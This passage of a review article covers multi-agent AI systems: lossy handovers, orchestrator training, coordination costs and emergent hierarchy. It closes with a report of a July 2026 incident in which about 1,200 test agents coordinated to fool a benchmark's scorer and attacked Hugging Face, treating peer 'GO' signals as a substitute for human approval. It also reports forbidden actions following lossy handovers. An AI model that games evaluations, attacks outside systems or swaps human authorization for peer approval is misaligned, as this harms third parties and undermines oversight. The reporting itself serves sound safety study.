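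A constraint can lose its force even when the handover still mentions it. One handover described the missing approval as a formality that should not hold up the deadline, and the next agent acknowledged that approval was missing and asked to send the document anyway. When handovers left the problem for someone else to resolve, 77% of constraints lost their force and 61% of runs ended in a forbidden action. The researchers introduced these distortions deliberately, so the figures show how much harm each kind does, not how often it occurs in ordinary work. Forbidden actions fell from 81% to zero when the researchers added an explicit label telling the next agent to stop, but only to 73% when they added just a description of the missing approval.

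Handovers also lose what an agent has only partly worked out. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Yibo Liu (2026) built 56 small text games whose hidden rules fit into 300 characters. One agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In a chain, eight copies of the same model played one round each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters. After eight rounds, the chain had learned about as much as the single agent had after four. All six models Liu tested showed a loss.

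When each new copy received the full record of earlier rounds, the chain did as well as the single agent, so changing the agent did not itself hurt performance. When copies passed notes instead, most of the loss in performance came from writing each note using only the previous note and one round of play. A clue that makes sense only after several rounds is lost if the first writer doesn't see why it matters. When the writer could consult the full record, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games with the largest losses. This requires the writer, but not the next player, to read more tokens. Asking for evidence or a structured list of findings made little difference.

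### How often delegation fails

The best-known early count of failures is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it lists 14 kinds of failure in three groups and covers 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. The frameworks included ChatDev. The three groups are problems with the system's design (including its task and role specifications), agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of the result. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not remove all these failures, because capable members can still fail in a badly designed organization.

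*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to a newer system for diagnostic investigations. Failures between agents had a prevalence of 32.3%. Within that group, agents drifted from the assigned task in 7.4% of cases and failed to ask for clarification in 6.8%, but withheld information in only 0.8%. The last figure may be too low, because withheld information is harder to spot than an ignored instruction. The reader has to know what the agent should have passed on.

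*AppSci-Bench* (2026) looked for omissions directly, in a test where an orchestrator and its subagents built software. It counted a loss when the orchestrator knew a required detail, such as the name of a data field, but put it in none of its briefs. This happened in 29 of 292 builds (9.9%). The true rate is probably higher, because a detail that arrived after a subagent had written the code counted as the subagent's error. Among builds for checking regulatory compliance, those with a loss scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the rest. Harder tasks may explain some of that gap, since they have more details to lose.

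### Why models delegate badly without training

Models mostly learn to use tools by doing whole tasks themselves. In a typical training run, one agent reads the files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again, all in one context. It gets little practice at writing instructions for an agent that has seen none of this. Rui Liu argues in *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026) that this lack of practice explains much of the trouble with delegation.

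Liu's experiment used 200 real software bugs from a standard benchmark. For each bug, a manager read the report, sent workers to investigate, wrote a plan and reviewed the repair. Only the workers could open the code. The strong model was Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the weak one was GPT-5-mini.

| Arrangement | Bugs fixed | Strong-model tokens per bug | Weak-model tokens per bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong manager, weak worker | 124 of 200 (62%) | 6,600 | 60,000 |
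| Strong model alone | 120 of 200 (60%) | 30,000 | 0 |
| Strong reviewer, weak worker | 106 of 199 (53%) | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Weak model alone | 101 of 200 (51%) | 0 | 15,000 |
| Weak manager, weak worker | 21 of 50 (42%) | 0 | 75,000 |

The token figures are estimates. The last row is the only one in which a model managed a copy of itself. On the same 50 bugs, the weak model alone fixed 22, so the copies did about as well while using five times as many tokens. Liu concludes that a manager must be more capable than its worker, but a difference of one bug is too small to show that. The benefit of a strong manager is clearer. A strong manager raised the weak worker's success rate by 11 percentage points, whereas a strong reviewer that gave no initial direction raised it by only two. The managed workers also used about twice as many tokens as the reviewed ones, so some of the difference may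 come from extra work.

Liu had first let managers read the code, but they then stopped sending workers to investigate. They opened a file, compared it with what they remembered and wrongly declared the bug already fixed. These managers solved none or one of five development bugs. Managers without access to files solved two, and three once they could ask for further investigation. The change in behaviour is more informative than these scores, because five bugs are too few to measure the benefit and even the same set-up solved four of ten bugs in one run and five in another.

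Taking away the models' access to the files did not make them good managers. Some asked a human to approve access, and one early manager produced 317 investigation tasks for a single bug. The weak model also had trouble as a worker, often describing its plans instead of carrying them out. Liu did not train a model to delegate, so the experiment cannot show that training is the cause.

Avalon-M1 provides better evidence. Zarov and colleagues found that their trained model scored higher on 12 of 16 benchmarks when organized into a team than when used alone. The same harness lowered Nemotron 3 Super's scores on 12 of the 16, though that model was built from the same base and differed only in its later training.

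### Kimi's trained orchestrator

Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, learned to orchestrate subagents through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes training the orchestrator while keeping the subagents' weights fixed. The subagents run on earlier versions of the model, and training starts with smaller subagents to save computing power. During training, they are therefore closely related to the orchestrator but not exact copies of it.

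The researchers froze the subagents for two reasons. First, credit is hard to assign. A group of agents can reach the right answer even if one subagent made a mistake, or fail even if most of them worked well, so the final result is a poor guide to which subagent's behaviour to reinforce. Second, if the subagents kept changing, the orchestrator would have to keep relearning what to send them. With frozen subagents, it can treat their reports like results from any other tool. The drawback is that the subagents don't learn to write better reports, even though some of the losses that Stojanovska and colleagues found began in such reports. Zarov and colleagues instead trained all the agents together.

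An orchestrator in training can also give up on delegation. Kimi's announcement of the model calls this *serial collapse* and describes it as a common failure. It is easy to see how it happens. Early attempts to delegate go badly, working alone earns more, and training reinforces working alone before the model has learned to delegate well. To prevent this, the team used the reward

r = λ₁·r_parallel + λ₂·r_finish + r_perf.

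The first term rewards starting subagents, the middle term rewards subtasks that subagents complete, and the last rewards the quality of the final result. Without the middle term, the orchestrator could collect the first reward by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do. During training, the team gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end only the final result counted.

The method also limits *critical steps*, which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent at each stage. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to divide 40 steps of work among four subagents. Giving each subagent ten steps results in 11 critical steps, while giving one 25 and the others five each results in 26. The orchestrator therefore does better by dividing the work evenly, and adding subagents helps only if it shortens the longest part.

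The team reports that the trained orchestrator scored 79.0% on a test that required searching many sources, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and cut the time by a factor of up to 4.5. Kimi K2.5 could run up to 100 subagents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, gives the limit for its successor, K2.6, as 300 subagents and 4,000 steps.

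The skill may not carry over well to other harnesses. In SwarmBench, Kimi K2.5 kept more subagents running at once than any other orchestrator, but ranked ninth of ten on average score. It did relatively well on tasks that depended on choosing and briefing subagents, but ranked second from last on wide searches, which its training had emphasized. Gao and colleagues barred orchestrators from using tools and supplied subagents from a mixed pool of models, so Kimi had to manage workers unlike those it had trained with.

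### Which roles get used

An orchestrator sometimes uses only a few of the roles available to it. *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?* (Zhu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) simulated a year at a software company with a boss, managers and workers in 11 roles. It ran the company on six models in turn, keeping the roles and background the same. The harness broke plans down from the year to the week and sent each task to the worker whose role description fitted it best.

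An experienced manager set out how much of the work each role should get. Product managers, marketing specialists and data analysts were each meant to get 15%, and testers, designers, front-end engineers and the engineers who run the systems 5% each. Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 used more of the roles and came closer to these shares. Weaker models, especially GLM-4-Flash, repeatedly gave work to some roles and left others largely idle.

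The models that spread work more widely also followed their plans better. Gemini eventually completed 98.6% of the items in its weekly plans, and GLM completed 68.2%. Llama 3.1 70B did not produce plans orderly enough to score. An idle role is not necessarily a fault, because the target shares reflect one person's view of one imaginary company, and a model that needs no separate designer may be right not to use one. All six models are also old by the standards of late 2026. Still, the study shows that the same organization chart can produce different working organizations depending on which model fills it.

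### Delegating to a copy and to a person

A developer can test a model once and expect every copy to have much the same skills, whereas a human manager learns over months what an employee can do. Orchestrators do not always take this into account. The orchestrator that rejected the correct publication date was running on the same model as its subagent and had been told that the subagent specialized in factual questions.

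An employee may also hide a failed attempt because they want to protect a promotion or avoid blame. A copy has no career to protect and no personal liability for what it does on another's behalf, but it can still leave failed attempts out of its answer.

The larger difference is what the worker already knows. An employee given a vague request can draw on earlier projects and the firm's habits, or ask a colleague. In *AppSci-Bench*, every call to a subagent started a new conversation, so the subagent knew only what was in the orchestrator's brief and the files in the shared workspace. The orchestrator had instructions to "include relevant context", but it had to work out for itself what context the subagent lacked.

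People may also be better than copies of a model at passing on what they have learned. Yibo Liu's games follow an earlier experiment in which chains of eight people played unfamiliar video games and left messages for the next player. Those chains improved about as fast as individuals who kept playing. In Liu's games, chains of copies progressed at about half the speed of a single agent. The comparison is rough because the human players had two lives each and played different games.

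## When teams of copies grow managers

An orchestrator with five subagents can read every report itself, but one with five hundred would run out of context long before finishing. A team without an orchestrator has the same problem if every member tries to follow all the others. Human firms add managers at this point, and economists have studied when doing so is worthwhile.

### The cost of keeping in touch

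In 1993 Roy Radner, one of the founders of team theory, modelled managers as processors that combine information in parallel. Suppose a firm receives 64 reports and a manager needs a minute to read each report or summary. A single manager takes 64 minutes. If eight managers read eight reports each and a ninth reads their eight summaries, the job takes 16 minutes. Three levels, with each manager reading four items, take 12 minutes and require 21 managers. Six levels, with each manager reading two, require 63 managers and still take 12 minutes. Extra managers save less and less time because some of them have to combine what the others produce.

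In 1994, Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont added a cost for each communication link. According to Zarov and colleagues' summary of the result, the efficient network is typically a hierarchy in which the other members' information passes through one member.

Zarov and colleagues use a simpler model for teams of agents. Each communication channel takes up a fraction c of the time of the agent at either end. If all n agents talk to one another, each has n − 1 channels, so the share of time spent coordinating is

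u = c(n − 1).

A reporting tree connects the same agents with n − 1 channels in total. Each channel has two ends, so the average agent has 2(n − 1)/n of them, and

u = 2c(n − 1)/n.

With c = 0.05 and nine agents, coordination takes 40% of each agent's time in the fully connected team and about 9% on average in the tree. At 21 agents, the fully connected team has no time left for work, while the tree's average stays below 10% at any size.

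The chief executive's load can be much higher than that average. If it manages eight specialists directly, it spends 40% of its time on them, and each specialist spends 5% on the chief executive. If it instead manages two leads with three specialists each, the average is still 9%, but nobody spends more than 20%. A middle layer therefore reduces the chief executive's load without reducing the total, but it adds another handover where a specialist's news can get lost.

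### How Avalon-M1 learned to organize

Avalon-M1, a model with 120 billion parameters, shows what happens to a company of copies when training rewards only its joint result. The chief executive first decides how many specialists to hire, up to eight, and writes a title and description for each. The agents share files, a message board and an archive for longer documents. They can follow a channel in full, receive only snippets or mute it. An agent receives messages only at its next turn, so they never interrupt its work.

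The model first learned from about 38,000 examples written by another model, GLM-5.2. It then practised in 147 environments, including ones for building software, trading and scientific research. It made 16 attempts at each task, and Zarov and colleagues added up the rewards of all the agents in each attempt. As in Jha and colleagues' training, every member of a successful team then received the same credit, even if it had done nothing useful.

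Agents that share a reward have no reason to work in parallel if one agent can earn as much by working longer. Zarov and colleagues therefore stopped each attempt at a deadline, which rose from two hours to just over five during training. They also penalized companies that hired fewer specialists than their limit allowed. About a fifth of the attempts used a single agent, so the model practised working alone too.

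Early in training, every specialist typically reported to the chief executive. In the 15 environments where companies built software from scratch, leads made up about 1% of hires for the first 80 of 200 training steps, then rose steadily to 11%. One lead among eight hires would be 12.5%. In one company from late in training, which had to build a football management game, a lead developer wrote the first version and others extended it. The data specialists and an independent tester still worked directly with the chief executive.

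The opening plans also changed. At first, 71% of them divided the program into components and gave each to a different agent, while 22% had one agent write most of the code and others test and review it. By the end, those shares were 36% and 49%. A judge model classified the plans, and its labels matched a human check 95% of the time.

Companies also reviewed more of their own work. The share of companies with at least one peer review, meaning a message that assessed a teammate's work and gave a verdict, rose from 40% to 67%. Hires with titles such as verifier, reviewer or auditor rose from 13% to 26% of the total. Companies used 2,900 tokens per hour of activity on writing and reading reviews, up from 900. These figures don't measure how many mistakes the reviews caught.

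Lead roles appeared mainly in software work. In simulated businesses, the share of roles concerned with risk rose by 5.8 percentage points. In research environments, hiring shifted from researchers to verifiers.

### Why the lead builds

In Radner's model, a middle manager reads its subordinates' reports and passes a summary upwards. The leads in Avalon-M1 instead made twice as many tool calls that advanced the product as other specialists, and spent only 6.5% of their calls on coordination, compared with 31% for the rest. They took in about five times as much text from teammates as they sent to the chief executive.

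The lead was still the centre of the company's communication. Specialists read its trace 15 times as often as another specialist's and sent it 3.3 times as many messages. The chief executive inspected the lead's trace 25 times as often as the other specialists' traces. It also looked at the other specialists 89% less than at comparable specialists in companies without a lead.

Zarov and colleagues compare this arrangement to the *surgical team*, an idea Fred Brooks credits to Harlan Mills in *The Mythical Man-Month*. One programmer does the main work, as a surgeon does, and the others assist. In a project to write a chess engine, the lead reported that 1,150 of 1,270 tests were passing. It sorted the failures into three groups and named the teammate already working on each.

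The lead did not become a summarizer, probably in part because the harness let any agent open a teammate's trace. The chief executive could therefore follow the build without a report. The agent that wrote most of the code also had the most useful trace to read. A human firm might promote an employee to manager for their experience or judgement, but among the copies this agent stood out because it had the best context for answering questions about the program.

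The companies' communication fits the tree better than the fully connected model. The share of working time spent on coordination rose from 12% with one specialist to 30% with eight. With two agents, both formulas reduce to c, so c is probably about 0.12. For nine agents, the tree formula then gives 21% and the fully connected one 96%. When Zarov and colleagues fitted the formulas to all team sizes together, the largest companies spent only a slightly larger share of their time on coordination than the tree formula predicted. Specialists did this extra coordination directly with each other, not through the chief executive.

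Among attempts at the same task, companies that coordinated very little and those that coordinated heavily both scored below average. Large teams scored best when they spent 15% to 20% of their working time coordinating. Companies with eight specialists averaged 30%, which may have been more than was useful, though companies may also coordinate more because they are already in trouble.

Larger companies wrote more code, but not in proportion to their size. Lines of code grew roughly as N^0.41, where N is the number of specialists, so doubling the specialists produced about a third more code. The exponent was 0.66 on open-ended tasks and 0.31 on those with a fixed answer or specification. Part of this slow growth may be an artefact of how N is counted, because it leaves out the chief executive, which also writes code. Lines of code are also a poor measure of useful work.

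### Where the company beat a single agent

The average score across 16 benchmarks and all team sizes, including single agents, rose from 46.3% to 51.8% during training. After training, a company with eight hires scored on average 3.6 percentage points higher than a single agent. The benefit varied widely between tasks and did not always increase with company size. The table gives percentage scores for six of the benchmarks. "Longer" is a single agent that had to produce as many tokens as the eight-hire company before it could submit. "Independent" is eight agents that worked separately, and another copy then chose one of their answers.

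| Benchmark | Single agent | Two hires | Four hires | Eight hires | Longer | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (olympiad proofs) | 23.8 | 43.7 | 45.2 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| DRACO-Internal (research reports) | 50.5 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
| BrowseComp-Internal (searching for facts) | 19.3 | 29.3 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
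| SWE-Bench Pro V2 Hard (software repair) | 27.5 | 35.3 | 29.4 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 48.3 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

The company did best on professional work and research reports, where several agents could each contribute a part. Independent agents did better on searches for a single fact, because at least one of the eight attempts often succeeded and the selector could recognize the answer. The company with eight hires did worse than a single agent on both coding benchmarks in the table. In a betting test, it lost 23% of its money, while the single agent lost 4%.

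Much of the company's advantage came from using more tokens. On the benchmarks where it beat the single agent, letting that agent work longer recovered about four fifths of the gain. Across the 14 benchmarks with independent teams, the company led those teams by less than a point on average.

The clearer benefit is speed. The company reached similar scores about three times as fast as one agent working for longer, and nearly twice as fast as independent agents. An olympiad proof took it 48 minutes on average, compared with 132 for the single agent. Zarov and colleagues calculated these times from assumed rates for reading and writing tokens, to exclude delays caused by busy servers.

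A company needs time to make up for the effort of setting itself up. When the researchers limited the research phase on DRACO to three minutes, the single agent did better, but with five minutes or more the company did. In 1960, Mauk Mulder found a similar pattern in experiments on small human groups, where those with a central member did worse early on and better later. Over 12 hours of research and engineering tasks, Avalon-M1's companies with two or four hires overtook the single agent after about 24 minutes, though they finished only about a point ahead. The company with eight hires finished slightly behind.

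Tests of commercial models have also had mixed results. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams in a coding test, using GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each at two levels of reasoning effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and the scores differed significantly in only one of the four comparisons.

Leads became common when Avalon-M1's companies built software, but those companies did little or no better than a single agent on software benchmarks. One explanation is that the hiring penalty forced the companies to use teams, and training then found the best way to organize them. If one agent can write a program about as well as nine, it makes sense for one agent to write most of it and for the others to test and review it. A comparison with companies that could not appoint leads would show whether leads raised scores, but Zarov and colleagues did not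 run one.

### Layers without training for them

A middle layer can also form during a single task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers teams of up to a hundred agents. Citing it, Zarov and colleagues describe one team that worked with only messaging tools on proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A dozen helpers became sub-leads between the lead and the rest. Another team running on the same model formed no middle layer on a knowledge-base task.

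The cost model suggests why a team of this size might need sub-leads. At c = 0.05, a lead that worked directly with 99 helpers would need about five times as much time as it has. With a dozen sub-leads, it would spend 60% of its time on them, and each sub-lead would spend about 40% of its time on the lead and roughly seven helpers.

This doesn't explain why the other team stayed flat, but the type of work may. Organization theorists distinguish *pooled interdependence*, where members contribute separately to a shared result, from *sequential interdependence*, where one activity must finish before another can start. A long proof has many steps that rest on earlier ones, so someone has to keep track of what is ready. If the parts of the knowledge base were largely independent, the agents had less to coordinate.

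In *Organizational principles enable collective intelligence in embodied AI*, Ji, Hyun and Chen (2026) used different types of manager in simulated teams that fought wildfires. One type gave out work that agents could do at the same time, such as searching different areas. Another divided a mission into phases and started each only when the previous one was complete. For example, drones might have to find a fire before helicopters could carry firefighters to it. Managers could supervise other managers, so teams on the larger missions had several levels of management.

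Across 25 missions with up to 50 agents, hierarchies that people designed in this way improved the final score by an average of 64% over four existing frameworks, and those that a language model designed improved it by 44%. Because Ji and colleagues compared whole systems, some of the gain may come from features other than the hierarchy.

Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, also found that the best structure depends on the task. The same ten agents gained up to 13 percentage points in the better of the structures tested. On 23 hard mathematics problems, independent agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol solved 35%, a team of four solved 57%, and an organization that worked in phases solved 78%. The phased system explored alternative lines of reasoning and had a team check each promising answer. Because the problem set was small, the gap between 57% and 78%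 is only five problems.

Some very large teams have almost no hierarchy. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The prompt appointed one lead and 999 helpers. It told the lead to divide the problem and assign the parts, and it told the helpers to ask the lead about anything unclear.

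If each helper had taken up even a thousandth of the lead's time, the lead would have had none left for anything else. But the agents could also claim tasks, share notes and record finished work in a common database, which served much the same purpose as the claim files in Carlini's leaderless compiler project. When agents can look up what needs doing in a shared record, they don't have to ask a manager as often.

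The team finished in 28.7 hours. An earlier proof had taken dozens of agents and a researcher 11 days, on a platform that tracked which statements were ready to prove. The new team used a third as many output tokens, but it also started with 47 lemmas from the earlier proof and ran on a different model. The comparison therefore shows that such a team can work without the platform and the researcher, but it doesn't show how much the team's own organization helped.

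In early 2026, Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, had a large group of agents build a web browser from scratch. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes how Cursor compared its older and newer systems by having each build SQLite, a database program. The newer system arranged its agents as a tree and achieved similar quality at a fraction of the cost. Lin credits better coordination, but Cursor had also given the agents their own version-control system, so the saving may not come from the tree alone.

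People made some of the most important organizational decisions in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. According to Zarov and colleagues, OpenAI divided its agents into groups whose members could message one another, and the group that produced the proof had around 10,000 agents running at once. Researchers chose which version of the problem each group received and moved agents between problems. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to pass ideas between groups.

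People were therefore the top level of this organization and the link between its groups. Zarov and colleagues describe no ranks among the agents within a group, but 10,000 agents could hardly all have communicated with one another, since they form about 50 million pairs. OpenAI did not try the problem with a single agent, so nobody can say how much of the success came from the organization.

### What rank and authority do

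Hierarchy also gives some agents more influence than others. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) adapted a 1972 experiment on how people respond to a partner's status. Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, read the same film review and each rated how positive it was. Each copy then learned both copies' statuses, saw its partner's rating and could change its own.

When one copy had the label "senior expert and team leader" and the other "junior trainee", the junior moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials and the senior in 24%. The copies had the same weights and had read the same text, so there was no reason to trust the senior's rating more than the junior's.

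Differences in ability mattered more than labels when Barkett paired the model with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. The weaker model deferred in at least about three quarters of trials, whatever its label. The stronger one deferred in 37% of trials when labeled senior and about 75% when labeled junior. The models are old and the task was subjective. Because the experimenter supplied the labels, the result shows that copies respond to rank, but not that they create ranks among themselves.

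Titles had little effect in Anthropic's game-building teams or in the ball-collecting test, but the agents in both had to decide who would do what, whereas those in Barkett's experiment only had to decide whose opinion to follow.

Agachan and colleagues found that formal authority can make a product worse in a paired test of teams writing laptop reports. Teams whose manager could demand revisions used 51.5% more tokens than the other teams, and their reports contained 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could". Before any revision, their drafts were statistically indistinguishable from the other teams' reports on measures of the text, including hedging. Each revision was associated with a 0.14-point drop in clarity on a five-point scale.

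The manager chose the number of revisions and may have demanded more for weaker drafts, so the figure of 0.14 is less reliable than the comparison between teams. The overall difference was also small. Usefulness ratings averaged 4.72 without the authority to demand revisions and 4.62 with it.

Agachan and colleagues draw on research showing that language models tend to follow an authoritative correction even when it is wrong. A writer told to fix a vague problem can add qualifications instead of improving the analysis. They conclude that a manager's authority helps when the manager can verify the work and hurts when it can only give feedback. Their experiment supports the second half, since the manager had no answer key for the strategic advice in the reports. The first half is plausible but comes from outside the experiment. Avalon-M1's chess lead, for example, could use 1,270 tests to find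 what still needed fixing.

### Whether the hierarchy was there from the start

People may have supplied much of this hierarchy in advance. Avalon-M1's harness appoints a chief executive, provides tools for reporting to it and for hiring and firing, and requires every hire to have a role. The training penalized small companies. The model was also trained on human writing about firms, as presumably was the model that wrote its 38,000 examples. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that these influences may explain many of their findings.

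The harness and the model's earlier reading explain the chief executive and probably the job titles, but not when the leads appeared. Both were the same at step 1 as at step 200, yet leads stayed rare for 80 steps and then multiplied. The deadline and the mix of tasks did change during training, and longer tasks might have called for more leads. But the share of leads also rose from about 2% to 8.2% on separate research and engineering tasks, where the time limit was always 12 hours. The change in the weights is therefore the more likely cause.

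Training could still have made a familiar form more frequent rather than created a new one. Lead engineers who write much of the code are common in human software teams, and Avalon-M1's training data could have included descriptions of surgical teams from discussions of Brooks's book. All the figures on leads also come from one training run, so another run might produce a different arrangement.

The hundred-agent teams provide some evidence from a plainer harness, which gave them only messaging tools. They too had a lead and ran on a model trained on human text, and Anthropic may have trained that model for teamwork. But if knowing about firms were enough to produce layers of management, both teams should have formed them. One team stayed flat, which suggests that the task also matters, though two tasks are too few to be sure.

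Supplying a hierarchy does not guarantee that it works, either. Dochkina's teams scored lower when one agent assigned all the roles than when each agent read the work that earlier agents had finished, and models without Avalon-M1's training mostly lost points in its harness. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) writes that he had expected people to have to design organizations of agents carefully, much as they build a company, but now thinks AI can learn to organize work too. Avalon-M1 supports this view for the layer below the chief executive, but people chose the chief executive, the company's maximum size and what its members could see.

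Zarov and colleagues suggest starting instead with a group of agents that must organize themselves. If training began with equals, with no titles or chief executive, and leads still appeared in several separate runs, the harness could not explain them. The influence of human writing would be harder to remove, because a model needs that writing to learn language.

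## The unplanned organization of 1,200 agents in July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents formed an organization, although they had no titles, chief executive or permission to communicate. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant each to work alone. The 1,200 found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets.

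Two accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on the board and about 1,300 traces. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of advanced AI. The three used AI agents to read most of the material, so many of their counts are approximate. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), with a technical report.

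About 95% of the agents involved ran on one internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents that had started separately formed large teams. This surprised Cotra (2026), who had expected to find a few separate break-outs, or one agent with several subagents (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*).

### A common aim and a common mistake

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Some of the tasks are impossible because the flaw offers no route to the data, and the test's creators put their share at 30% to 40%. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed.

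Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. They had read the paper describing the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check their traces and reject any answer obtained this way, so they did not simply submit the answers. Agents with impossible tasks therefore all needed a general way to fool the scorer. Most of the board's large projects, including the attack on Hugging Face, were attempts to find one or to learn how the scorer worked.

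The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the answer, so they could have received full marks on the first day instead of spending the rest of the week on a nonexistent obstacle.

| Date (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | During training, agents begin leaving one another notes on an internal software service |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents brings the service down; OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the notes |
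| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July, 23:00 | An agent posts the first request for help on what becomes the main board |
| 9 July, morning | A second agent takes over the founder's research and begins assigning work |
| 10 July | An agent gains access to Hugging Face accounts and shares it |
| 11 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's servers, and most of the board joins the attack |
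| 12 July, 01:30 | Many agents stop at the same moment, including key coordinators |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it stops the tests |

### A founder and its successor

The founder called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It had decided that the task was impossible, noticed that other agents used the same service, and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The founder seems not to have realized that they were following its example, since it reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. It was partly right, because other agents had opened a different board about five hours earlier. The founder did not know about that board, which never became as popular.

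About ten hours after the first message, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself and asked for the founder's notes. The founder recognized it as an "exact duplicate" that could "take over research" and sent it a file of findings and current projects. The new agent thanked the founder and skipped an inspection that the notes described as done.

This handover had advantages over those in Yibo Liu's text games, where each copy had 300 characters to pass on what it knew. The founder could send a long file and was still running afterwards. But the founder also passed on the mistaken belief that the scorer would check how an agent had obtained its answer. A successor running on the same model, with the same task, had little reason to doubt that belief.

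The successor complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and decided to build a system for delegating work instead of doing everything itself. It sent hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it issued about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and that its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to 5% by 11 July as other coordinators took over. Agents that received its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the successor. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

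The successor was therefore influential, but other agents issued most of the assignments, and it could not hire or dismiss anyone. The founder's notes and a large budget set it apart from other copies. OpenAI had not intended to choose a leader when it gave agents different budgets, but an agent that could run for days was better placed to direct long projects than one with hours left.

Agents probably used the board more to share information than to direct each other's work. Of the messages sent between 7 and 13 July, Wijk and colleagues counted about 37,400 that shared information or ideas, 19,300 questions or requests, 6,700 results and 3,800 that coordinated work. They sorted messages mainly by their opening labels, so an assignment inside a reply would count as information.

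### Lanes and rules

Agents divided the larger projects into what they called "lanes". In the attack on Hugging Face, some looked for weaknesses, others for credentials, and others handled communication. Several coordinators assigned agents to lanes, but many newcomers picked one that was open. Agents with the same task also formed small teams.

As more agents used the same tools and files, they began to interfere with one another. They developed a few standard words to prevent this. An agent used HOLD to ask others to wait, STOP to tell them to stop what they were doing, and VETO to block a proposed action. An *owner* was the one agent allowed to change a shared resource.

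One team showed how these rules could work together. A file that the team needed disappeared, and its owner, Agent B, did not respond. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked up what a teammate had done in a similar case, announced a countdown so that others could object, and restored the file when nobody did. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over.

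The agents enforced these rules only by expecting one another to follow them, and many did. When one coordinator asked the "swarm" to hold while it prepared to copy data from Hugging Face, OpenAI found other agents reasoning that they needed to respect the request and wait for permission.

The same rules could make a harmful action seem legitimate. One agent paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognized that neither its instructions nor its user had authorized this. Another agent, which had no authority to give permission, then posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first took the message as authorization. A different agent found credentials for a cloud service and noted that the board had no HOLD against using them. The agents had invented these signals to avoid collisions, but some treated a GO or the absence of a HOLD as a substitute for human approval.

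### Two inventions of the mailbox

The board's main list soon became too long to search easily. On the evening of 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently without having seen the first mailbox, created its own and told its peers how to leave messages there.

This version spread slowly at first. A teammate took about five hours to send its first message to the new mailbox, and later made one of its own. About eight hours after the second invention, another agent set up a mailbox, and a fourth agent inspected it and copied the pattern within seven minutes. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent about 19,500 messages through mailboxes.

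The agents' shared weights may explain why two of them invented the mailbox. But it could only become a convention if other agents saw it and used it, and the first inventor never got them to do so.

Some agents began adding cryptographic signatures to their messages because anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action. Writing style would have been a poor guide to who had sent a message, since copies of one model tend to write alike. Signatures let agents check that two messages came from the same sender. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published the keys needed for this check and had sent 429 signed messages.

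A signature could not prove that other agents should obey its owner, or even that the owner had the best claim to its name. Not every agent verified signatures. One noticed that a message was signed and considered verifying the signature, but ran the script it had received without doing so and reported that it had acted on signed authority.

### How most of the board joined the attack

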